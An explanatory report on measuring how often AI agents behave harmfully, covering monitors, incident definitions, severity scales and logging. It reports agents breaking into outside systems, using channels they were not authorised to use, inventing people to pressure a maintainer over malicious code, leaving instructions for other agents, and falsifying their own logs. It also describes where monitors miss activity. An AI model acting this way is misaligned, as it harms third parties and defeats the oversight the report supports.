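# Measuring how often AI agents behave harmfully, under which conditions, and how far the behaviour spreads

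## The three questions and what is needed to answer them

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to work through a task by itself. It plans, calls tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, reads the results and chooses the next step. Companies use agents to write software, gather data and handle routine office work. While working, agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, such as entering a system without permission, deleting files or publishing private material. Measuring that behaviour means finding out how often it happens, what makes it more likely and how far its effects spread.

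The operator is the organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for what they do. It may be a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs its own models in research and testing, or a bank or software firm that deploys a model someone else built. A developer can usually inspect more of the model's reasoning, while a deploying company knows its own business systems better. Both face the same problem when their monitoring software raises some alerts and a manager, customer or regulator asks how much harm the agents are doing.

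Answering these questions after the fact is expensive. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day going through 50 petabytes of data to establish how far its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and that it had told over 100 organisations of potential unauthorised activity. The EU AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice call for developers to collect and analyse data on their systems after release, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies how to analyse it.

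The basic unit of such data is the run, also called a trajectory or transcript, which records one agent's work on one assigned task from start to end. It contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its messages, every tool call with its result, and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter as much as the final answer. For example, an OpenAI agent was synthesising publicly available figures on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that the monitoring system should have treated that sequence as a red flag. A reader who saw only the finished summary might have found nothing wrong.

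### The three questions

The first question is how many events occur per unit of activity in a stated period. An event is one occurrence of harmful agent behaviour that meets a written definition. The unit of activity may be a run, a single action or an hour of agent time, and the denominator is the total number of units in which the operator counts events. With E events in N runs, the rate is r = E/N. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template in which the analyst must fill in every part: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example, an operator might ask, "Among runs that had internet access, in how many per month did the agent enter a system without permission?"

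The second question is whether the rate of harmful behaviour differs between conditions, and by how much. A condition is a recorded feature of a run, such as the model version, the tools, the permissions, or a refusal the agent met during the run. Answering the question requires at least two rates, so harmless runs must be counted as well as harmful ones under each condition. For example, if a new model has ten harmful runs and the old one has two, the rates are the same if the new model did five times as many runs.

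The third question, on propagation, is how many events were caused by earlier ones and which outside systems they affected. An agent can leave a message or file that another agent reads and acts on, and it can alter someone else's website or code library. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into third-party systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An operator therefore cannot safely assume that its runs are independent. Eleven events in a month could be eleven separate failures, or one failure that led to ten others. The frequency is the same in both cases, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy.

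### What a count of alerts leaves out

A hypothetical operator's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month. An event occurs once in each of 500 of these runs, so the true rate is 0.05%, or one run in 2,000. The operator does not know at the start that the number is 500 and has to estimate it.

What it has is a monitor: a program, usually another AI model, that reads agent activity and marks some of it for review. Some monitors check each action before the agent carries it out, and others read the record later. The mark is a flag, and a flag is not yet a confirmed event. Suppose for the moment that the monitor reads every run, and that it sorts the month's work like this:

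| | Event occurred | Harmless run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,505 | 989,605 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Four terms describe the monitor's performance:

- Coverage is the share of agent activity that the operator records and the monitor reads, here 100%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the monitor flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
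- Specificity is the share of harmless runs that it leaves unflagged: 989,505 of 999,500, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that prove to be real events: 400 of 10,395, or about 3.8%.

Precision is low even though specificity is high, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 1,999 to one. Wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless runs produces about 20 false positives for every harmful run.

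The operator's dashboard shows only one number from this table, the 10,395 flags. Dividing it by a million runs gives a rate of about 1.04%, some 21 times the true one. If staff read all the flags and judge each correctly, they confirm 400 events and arrive at 0.04%, which is a fifth too low. The other 100 events are among the 989,605 unflagged runs, roughly one in every 9,900, and nothing in the flags indicates that they exist. The flag count also doesn't track changes in the true rate reliably. If an engineer adjusts the monitor so that specificity falls from 99% to 98% while sensitivity stays the same, the month's flags rise from 10,395 to 20,390 even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

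The assumed sensitivity of 80% is close to published figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, collects several. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that letting monitors see an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. Anthropic tested the monitoring of its training process on known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a training reward without doing the task properly, and reported that the monitoring reliably detected around 90%. Testing on known hacks measures sensitivity only to the misbehaviour that the testers thought to include. Arora lists four kinds that he expects present systems to miss: slow and persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, an agent's edits to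 its own activity logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose.

Incomplete coverage is a separate problem from low sensitivity, because even a sensitive monitor can't detect anything in a run it never reads. A METR staff member's three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring showed that it left out all traffic from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and missed the calls of subagents, the helper agents to which an agent hands parts of its task. Even a high coverage percentage is only weak reassurance. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of traffic as uncovered, yet its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on a set of cybersecurity evaluations where serious misbehaviour took place. For the imagined operator, 99.9% coverage would leave 1,000 runs unread, and those runs could contain all 500 events.

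Even a complete list of harmful events doesn't give a rate without a denominator, such as the number of agent runs, and public figures almost never include one. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* repeats a claim by unnamed sources, first reported by Axios, about how many incidents developers and security researchers are investigating. The total includes some ordinary internal tests, and the article doesn't give the number of runs. Incident databases also give very different totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, and the agent itself acted in 380 of them. The security firm Manifold lists 59 incidents, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, and ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* gives a total of 30 since 2022 for the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. These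 databases have different inclusion rules, so their totals don't estimate the same quantity.

Mengesha and colleagues explain why such counts are an unreliable measure of danger. A raw count rises if people notice and report incidents more readily, if the systems are used more, or if a given amount of use leads to harm more often. The number of reports may also bear little relation to the number of harmful occurrences. Mengesha and colleagues searched one public database for reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two reports for 2024, with an assessed harm count of two, and twelve for 2025, with an assessed count between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 reports described very many conversations.

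A lack of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats a harm with no observed incidents as "absence of evidence", since incidents may have gone undetected or unreported. Developers' own case reports have a similar limit. OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said nobody should take them as evidence of how often misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) occurs.

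Answering the second and third questions requires information that a flag may not include. To compare conditions, the operator has to know the model, tools and permissions of every run, flagged or not. Public disclosures often omit these details; only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with the exact model and version. To trace propagation, the operator has to know which agent read whose message or file. Without a record connecting them, flags on two runs look like unrelated failures, and when agents from different companies interact, part of that record is on another company's systems.

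### Capability, propensity and operational rate

Whether an operator with poor records of its own can use a figure from a published test depends on what the test measured. Capability is what an agent can do, and propensity is how readily it does it in a given situation. The frequency question is about the operational rate, which is how often the agent does it in actual use.

In experiments, an AI system's capabilities are not a reliable guide to its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capability profiles differ predictably in performance when they differ in tendencies such as risk aversion. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which places language models in simulated criminal scenarios, reports "over-harm" rates of 18.3% and 5.0% in models it presents as evidence that a low score on dangerous tasks does not make a model safer. Developers test both capability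 and propensity. When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in 2025, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) examined propensities such as self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, and separately examined the capability to undermine oversight.

Questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises tests that describe a scenario to a model and treat its response as a sign of how an agent would behave in deployment. In *VirtualCrime*, two Claude models both showed high refusal rates when questioned after the simulation, although their over-harm during it had differed widely.

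Propensity and operational rate are connected by how often each situation arises. If w is the share of runs that meet a certain situation, and p is the share of those in which the agent produces an event with its real tools and safeguards in place, then the operational rate is the sum of w × p over all situations:

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The imagined operator's 500 events could all come from runs in which a website refuses the agent access. If that happens in 5,000 runs a month and the agent breaks in during 10% of them, a test that staged the refusal every time would measure a rate of 10%, while the operational rate would be 0.05%. Both rates would be correct, even though the first is 200 times the second.

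In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 82,000 events. But the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some of the provider's safeguards to bring out the agents' full capabilities. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading the result as a failure rate for commercial products.

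Tests can also understate how often agents behave harmfully, because they leave out situations that no tester imagined. OpenAI researchers write that some failures appear only once models meet the full range of real-world use. Propensity estimates also become outdated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem for agents that deal with unfamiliar agents in open settings, where the mix of counterparties keeps changing and propensity changes with it. An operator can use test results to decide which situations to look for in its own runs, but to measure the rate, it has to decide what to count and then count those events in its runs.

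## Deciding what counts as an event and what to divide by

The definition of an event should be precise enough that two people who read the same run agree on whether it contains one. "The agent exceeded its authority" is too loose. One reviewer would count an agent that tried a password it had no right to use, even if the password failed, and another would count it only if the password worked.

A rule for counting events specifies five things: the boundary the operator gave the agent, the action that crosses it, whether anyone instructed that action, whether it succeeded, and how severe it was. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order, to show that permission to use a tool doesn't cover every use of it. The agent might be logged in to a shop with a company card on file, so nothing technical stops it from buying. The boundary therefore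 has to come from the assignment, not the list of permissions. The agent crosses it by submitting an order, but not by filling a basket. If a manager wrote "go ahead" during the run, the manager instructed the purchase, so it doesn't count as an event. Otherwise, the reviewer records whether the shop accepted the order and what it was for, since an order for $200,000 of machinery is more severe than one for $20 of paper.

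### Control incidents and near-misses

Three US agencies have published definitions that an operator can start from. On 16 October 2026 NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence" agents, their term for highly capable AI agents. The National Law Review gives the two definitions that matter for counting:

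- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions and thereby compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to set the scope of the task or to secure human oversight.
- A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

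The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes an action as uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides orders in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. They do the same if it results from a backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave that someone deliberately built in. Neither counts as a control incident, however much damage the agent does.

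The older definition of a security incident is broader than the new definitions in one way and narrower in another. It is broader because NIST's glossary definition of *security incident* includes anything that potentially jeopardises an information system, as well as an imminent threat that someone will violate a security policy. An attempt that a firewall stopped can therefore be a security incident, while under the new definitions it would usually be a near-miss. The older definition is narrower because it concerns harm to information systems and breaches of security policy. The National Law Review lists unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders among the possible control incidents, and neither requires anyone to break into a system. A company's security team and its AI team could report different totals from the same log without either making a mistake.

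The words "significant" and "implicit" leave reviewers the most discretion. The imagined operator might always treat three things as significant: contact with an outside person, use of a credential that the assignment didn't supply, and deletion of files outside the working folder. It should also write down its implicit boundaries in advance, because a reviewer who decides afterwards what the operator must have meant will probably be swayed by how badly the run turned out.

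An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, argues that the exclusion of prompt injection is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident happens. The investigator has an identity, its permissions and a log of actions to work from. Lebanon24's Arabic-language article *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this argument from a piece that BeyondTrust sponsored. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot for the companies that agents damage.

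Strictly, the definition depends on who directed the action, not on what the agent intended, and a good record can sometimes settle that. If the agent read a page containing planted orders just before it carried them out, a reviewer can find the page. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that nobody directed the action, since the reviewer may have overlooked it and a backdoor may leave no trace in the run. The operator can handle this by counting every boundary crossing first and separately recording whether the instruction came from nobody, an attacker or an unknown source. Suppose the imagined operator has found all 500 of its events, that 50 trace back to planted orders, and that reviewers can't decide about another 30. It then had 500 harmful events, of which between 420 and 450 were control incidents. Both figures are useful, because better filtering of what agents read would help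 with the 50 and might do nothing for the rest.

### Two hard cases

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the agent was told to attack a target. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, the machines were online, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had set no limits on where to look for the flag.

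These runs still fit the definition of a control incident. The intended scope, the practice network, was an implicit boundary, and nobody directed Claude at real companies. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, but that is a judgement about their cause and doesn't remove the runs from the count.

The count changes if the operator's rule requires the agent to know that it is crossing a boundary. The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the remaining run, an internal research model stopped when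 it concluded that its target was real, but it had already compromised the target. All six runs count as events if the rule ignores knowledge, but only four do if the rule requires it, or five if the reviewer decides that Mythos 5 knew enough. It is safer to ignore knowledge in the count and record the agent's apparent belief alongside it, because reviewers have to infer that belief from the model's written reasoning.

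The second case is a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The definition doesn't make clear whether the first agent counts as an "adversarial source". If it does, the later agents acted on instruction and their actions are outside the definition; otherwise, their actions are control incidents. An operator that wants to know how far harmful behaviour spreads should include these actions, because otherwise the count would miss events that one agent caused in another.

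AISI's most serious case also shows why the reviewer should record whether the agent crossed the boundary separately from whether it got what it wanted. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, but the agent had already used false identities on a real person, far outside its task, so this was a control incident and not a near-miss. It would have been a near-miss if a network filter had kept the agent from reaching GitHub. Operators can count blocked attempts like that only if they keep records of refused tool calls, which the agencies also recommend.

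### Scoring severity

A plain count of incidents gives a stray email the same weight as a break-in. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and it scores each one on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done.

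METR bases each scale's four tiers on the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. At the low end, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

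Such tiers help an operator choose controls. If all its events fall where routine monitoring would catch them, extending that monitoring to more runs is a sensible use of money. If some involve resistance to an investigation, the operator needs people who can isolate the agent and check its account against other records. METR found that 25 of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception, and that in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, but an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be included. METR also chose some of the incidents because they were interesting, so 25 in 44 is not an estimate of how often misbehaving agents deceive.

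METR's scales don't measure damage. Anthropic judged that the four Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact of its three incidents, because they obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. But the techniques in all three incidents were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, so they might score low on a scale based on how hard a human would find the same act. An operator should record money lost, data exposed and systems affected alongside the METR tiers.

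### Checking that reviewers agree

To find out whether its rule works, the operator can have two reviewers judge the same runs without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the imagined operator does this with 1,000 of its flagged runs:

| | Reviewer B: event | Reviewer B: no event | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A: event | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Reviewer A: no event | 10 | 945 | 955 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

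The reviewers agree on 975 runs, or 97.5%. That figure flatters them, because most flagged runs are harmless and two people who handed out the same numbers of labels at random would agree on about 92%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both say "event" is 0.045 × 0.040, and the chance that both say "no event" is 0.955 × 0.960. These sum to pₑ = 0.9186, so κ = (0.975 − 0.9186) / (1 − 0.9186), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

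Kappa depends on how common events are, so the operator should also report how often both reviewers saw an event among the runs where at least one did. Here that was 30 of 55 runs, or 55%. Across all 10,395 flags in the month, reviewer A's standard would give about 468 events and reviewer B's about 416, a difference of about 50 that is due to the reviewers rather than the agents.

The 25 disputed runs are the most useful to discuss. If most of the disputes concern an implicit boundary, the operator should write that boundary down and test the new wording on fresh runs, since the reviewers will remember the old ones. For severity tiers, a weighted form of kappa counts a two-tier disagreement more heavily than a one-tier disagreement.

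One of the reviewers may be an AI model, but the choice of model matters. Seven of METR's 44 incidents came from Anthropic's published safety documentation for Opus 4.7, which also did the grading. The three US agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family than the originating model cross-check them. Agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence that either is right, because they may make the same mistakes.

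### Choosing the denominator

Once the operator has a count of events, it can divide it by several measures of activity. Suppose that its runs average 40 actions and 15 minutes each and that, as in the earlier illustration, all 500 events occur among the 5,000 runs in which a website refuses the agent access.

| Denominator | Amount in the month | Rate for 500 events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) |
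| Actions | 40,000,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Agent-hours | 250,000 | 2 per 1,000 hours |
| Opportunities | 5,000 | 1 in 10 (10%) |

The rate per run is the easiest to explain to a customer, but it depends on how the operator divides the work into runs. If engineers combine the tasks in pairs, the month has 500,000 runs and the rate doubles to 0.1%, even though the agents do the same things as before. The rates per action and per hour stay the same.

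Dividing by the number of actions suits a monitor that checks every tool call, but it makes an agent that works in many small harmless steps look safer than one that does the same job in a few large steps. The result can differ considerably from a per-task rate. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust's research found that over four weeks coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. Dividing by agent-hours makes sense for agents that work for days without a clear end to their task. However, if faster hardware lets an agent do an hour's work in half an hour, the hourly rate doubles with no change in behaviour.

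An opportunity is a run in which the harmful act was possible. Dividing by opportunities comes closest to measuring propensity, because it leaves out runs in which the agent could not have committed the act. The operator has to define opportunities by features that were present before the agent made its choice, such as a website that refused access and a tool that could get around the refusal. If the operator counts only runs in which the agent looked for a way in, the rate will be too high, because those runs were already going wrong.

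A rate per opportunity can also fall while total harm grows. If the imagined operator's agents break in after 5% of refusals instead of 10%, but the number of refusals rises from 5,000 to 20,000, the month's events increase from 500 to 1,000. Publishing the rate per run alongside the rate per opportunity would show the increase.

### Two published rates that cannot be ranked

AISI's finding of unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 runs gives a rate of 8.2%. The average conceals large differences between the seven models in the test. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

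| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The 8.2% depends heavily on how many runs each model had. Weighting all seven models equally would give an average of 3.4%. Every figure in the table also depends on the test's open internet access and disabled safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

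Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the six incidents described above, or about one in 23,500 runs. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test, even if it failed, while Anthropic counted cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's most serious case, the attempt to plant code in a public project, would not have met Anthropic's definition because the maintainer rejected the code.

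The opportunities differed as well. AISI's agents all faced the same challenge with open internet access. Anthropic's runs, as BTW Media points out, varied in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity, and the company assembled them for a search after the fact, not to estimate a rate. Mythos 5 appears in both sets of results, but its runs aren't counted separately in the total of 141,006, so the results can't be compared even for that one model.

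The two organisations also differed in how hard they searched. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of its 122 runs. Anthropic used an AI agent to search a collection more than a thousand times as large. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

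The denominator has since changed too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a far larger scan. The original three incidents in 141,006 transcripts come to one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million come to about one in 120 million. Almost all of that apparent improvement comes from the added transcripts. The larger total can't give a meaningful rate unless we know in how many of those transcripts Claude could have reached a real system.

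### Counting one plan carried out by many agents

Anthropic's figures show how easily runs can be confused with incidents. Four of its six runs involved attacks on the same organisation, so it reported three incidents, but the article that Lebanon24 relays gives six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. The 19 actions AISI reported took place in ten runs, and AISI said they "were not separate incidents". Most were part of one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent.

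An operator can avoid confusion by keeping three counts: harmful actions, runs that contain at least one, and clusters of connected runs. A run with five harmful actions counts as one event in the per-run rate. The operator also gives each event a cluster number, and events that belong to the same plan share a number.

Suppose one of the imagined operator's agents writes a method for getting past website blocks into a shared folder, and 199 other agents read it and use it. These 200 runs are 200 events in one cluster. If the month's other 300 events are unconnected, there are 301 clusters. The event rate, which measures how much harmful activity took place, is still 0.05%. The rate at which such behaviour started independently is 301 per million runs, or about 0.03%. If reviewers had merged the 200 runs into one event, the reported event rate would have dropped by 40% because the agents had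 shared a method.

Reviewers should record why the runs in a cluster belong together. In AISI's test, later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. The Next Web adds that all four of Anthropic's incidents arose in evaluations by the same outside partner, and regards them as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. Closing a communication channel would help in a case like AISI's, whereas in Anthropic's the remedy was to correct the test environment.

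Agents can also divide a plan so that no single run breaks a rule. For example, one agent looks up a staff directory, another drafts a message, and a third sends it. Each stays within its own permissions, but together they trick an employee into giving up a password. A reviewer who judges each run separately would find no event. The agencies' definition can still count the group's actions as an event, because it covers an occurrence involving "one or more" agents. The operator can record one event for the group, assign it to the run that completed the violation, and note the other runs as contributors.

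## The records an operator has to keep

To apply these counting rules, an operator needs to be able to look up, perhaps months later, an agent's instructions, which site refused the agent access and whose file it had read. Running the task again often won't recover those facts, because an AI system may behave differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the difficulties raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

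To measure how often agents behave harmfully, an operator needs a register with one line for every run, including the harmless ones. The system that launches the runs should create the line before the agent starts. If it waits until the end, the register will omit runs that crashed or that someone stopped, including some that were stopped because they were going wrong. The operator also needs to keep the transcripts of harmless runs, at least for a while. If it later decides that reading a colleague's private calendar counts as a harmful event, it will have to recheck runs that nobody considered harmful at the time.

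To compare conditions, the operator has to record the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before any task), the tools, the permissions, the type of task, any refusals and the active safeguards in the same way for every run. In the earlier illustration, websites refused access in 5,000 runs and the agent broke in during 500 of them. Suppose staff enter refusals by hand, and note them in all 500 harmful runs but in only half of the 4,500 harmless ones. The measured rate of break-ins per refusal would then be 500 in 2,750, or 18%, when the true rate is 10%.

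The entries should describe the actual conditions of each run, which may differ from the planned ones. In Anthropic's evaluations, the prompt wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so a record copied from the prompt would have been wrong too. If the launching system had tried to reach an outside address at the start of each run and logged the result, the error would have shown up on the first day.

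To measure how far harmful behaviour spreads, an operator has to give an identifier to every agent and every helper that agent starts, and record who wrote and who read each message, file and memory entry (a note that an agent keeps for later runs). The record also needs version numbers, because a file that was harmless in the morning may contain a stolen password by the afternoon.

An invented record for one run might look like this:

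| Field | Entry | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and times | R-204817; 3 June, 10:02 to 10:19 | Count runs, and so calculate a rate per run |
| Task and who assigned it | Compare office chair prices; purchasing team | Say where the boundary lay or whether anyone instructed the act |
| Model and system prompt | Model M, version 4; prompt version 12 | Tell the effect of a new model from that of a new prompt |
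| Tools and permissions | Browser, shared folder; no purchases | Compare runs with different access |
| Safeguards | Web filter on; live monitor off | Tell a better-behaved agent from a better filter |
| Refusals | Supplier's site denied access at 10:07 | Count opportunities and near-misses |
| Actions, inputs and results | 38 tool calls | Confirm an event or judge its severity |
| Agents | A-12, which started helper A-31 | Say which agent acted |
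| Items read | File F-9, version 2, from run R-204655 | Tell a secondary case from an index case |
| Items written | File F-14, version 1 | Find the agents that came into contact with it |
| Monitoring | Monitor version 7 read all 38 calls; flag | Calculate coverage |
| Review | Event; cluster 88 | Separate confirmed events from false positives |

In this run, the helper used a password from file F-9 to get past the supplier's refusal. A reviewer can use the file entries to trace back to run R-204655, which wrote F-9, and forward to any run that read F-14.

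### Linking actions into a trace

When an agent starts helpers, their actions end up in several logs, often on several machines. Tracing puts them back together. Each operation produces a span, which is a record with its own number, a start and end time, and the number of the parent span that started it. All the spans from one piece of work share a trace number. Here is part of the invented run:

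| Span | Parent | Operation | Detail |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | none | Invoke agent | A-12 starts the price comparison |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | A-12 decides to hand over the supplier's site |
| 3 | 1 | Invoke agent | A-12 gives the site to A-31 |
| 4 | 3 | Execute tool | A-31 requests the page; the site denies access |
| 5 | 3 | Execute tool | A-31 reads file F-9 |
| 6 | 3 | Execute tool | A-31 logs in with a password from F-9 |

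An investigator who starts from the login in span 6 can see that A-31 logged in, that A-12 had given A-31 the job, and what the job was. If the software loses the parent number of span 3, A-31's actions become a separate fragment, and the investigator can't connect them to the purchasing team's assignment. Parent numbers also give the right order of events when clocks disagree. For example, if one machine's clock is two seconds behind, a helper may appear to have acted before anyone had started it.

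Software from different makers can produce one readable trace only if it uses the same names for the same things. Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* calls such an agreed vocabulary a semantic convention. The best-known source of these conventions is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. The companion *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model.

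In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still gave its agent conventions the status "Development", and they change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", version 1.39 added conventions for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools), and version 1.41 split the span for invoking an agent into two types. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software not to switch versions by default, so an operator's records may contain both old and new names. A search for the old name would miss every run recorded under the new one, and an engineer could mistake the result for a fall in activity. The operator should therefore store the version of the convention with each run.

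Honeycomb, which sells software for inspecting traces, gives two rules for systems with several agents: each helper must have its own name rather than its parent's, and the calling agent must record the hand-off. If A-31 had inherited the name A-12, the login would look like A-12's. Honeycomb also requires a conversation identifier on every span so that its software can group an agent's traces.

Even a trace that follows the conventions leaves out two things an operator needs. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the identity fields show which agent software ran, but not who authorised the agent to act or under what limits. A reviewer needs that information to decide whether an act was uninstructed. The trace also omits links between agents that share files. Parent numbers only link an agent to one that called it, so they don't connect an agent that leaves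 a file to an unrelated agent that opens it the next day. The operator has to connect the two traces using its own record of file reads and writes.

An identifier is also only useful if it belongs to a single agent. If ten agents share one account, the website they visit records only the account, and nobody can tell which agent did the damage. According to TechInformed, government guidance on AI agents recommends keeping a trusted registry that ties each identity to its authorised roles, and denying access to any agent or key not listed there. Saul (2026), who manages customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list their service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. The BeyondTrust expert cited by Lebanon24 suggests measuring a company's readiness by how quickly it can name every credential a given agent can use.

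NIST doesn't yet have a finished standard for any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature and names fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. It collects what practitioners said and wrote, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. Participants in the May 2026 workshop raised similar concerns and asked for, among other things, traceability across agents' workflows and records of their reasoning, since ordinary network and device monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised act. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to work on common practices for tracing AI systems and may update SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. That guide has had no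 meaningful update in two decades, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*.

### Records that the agent can't alter

An agent's transcript may be incomplete or false. An agent with a command line can change files on its machine, including its own log if it is stored there. Fortuna (2026), in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, considers this the most dangerous problem for investigators of AI incidents. Falsified transcripts played a part in the Hugging Face incident. Fortuna also says that many companies log only high-level status events, which show that an agent completed its task but not how.

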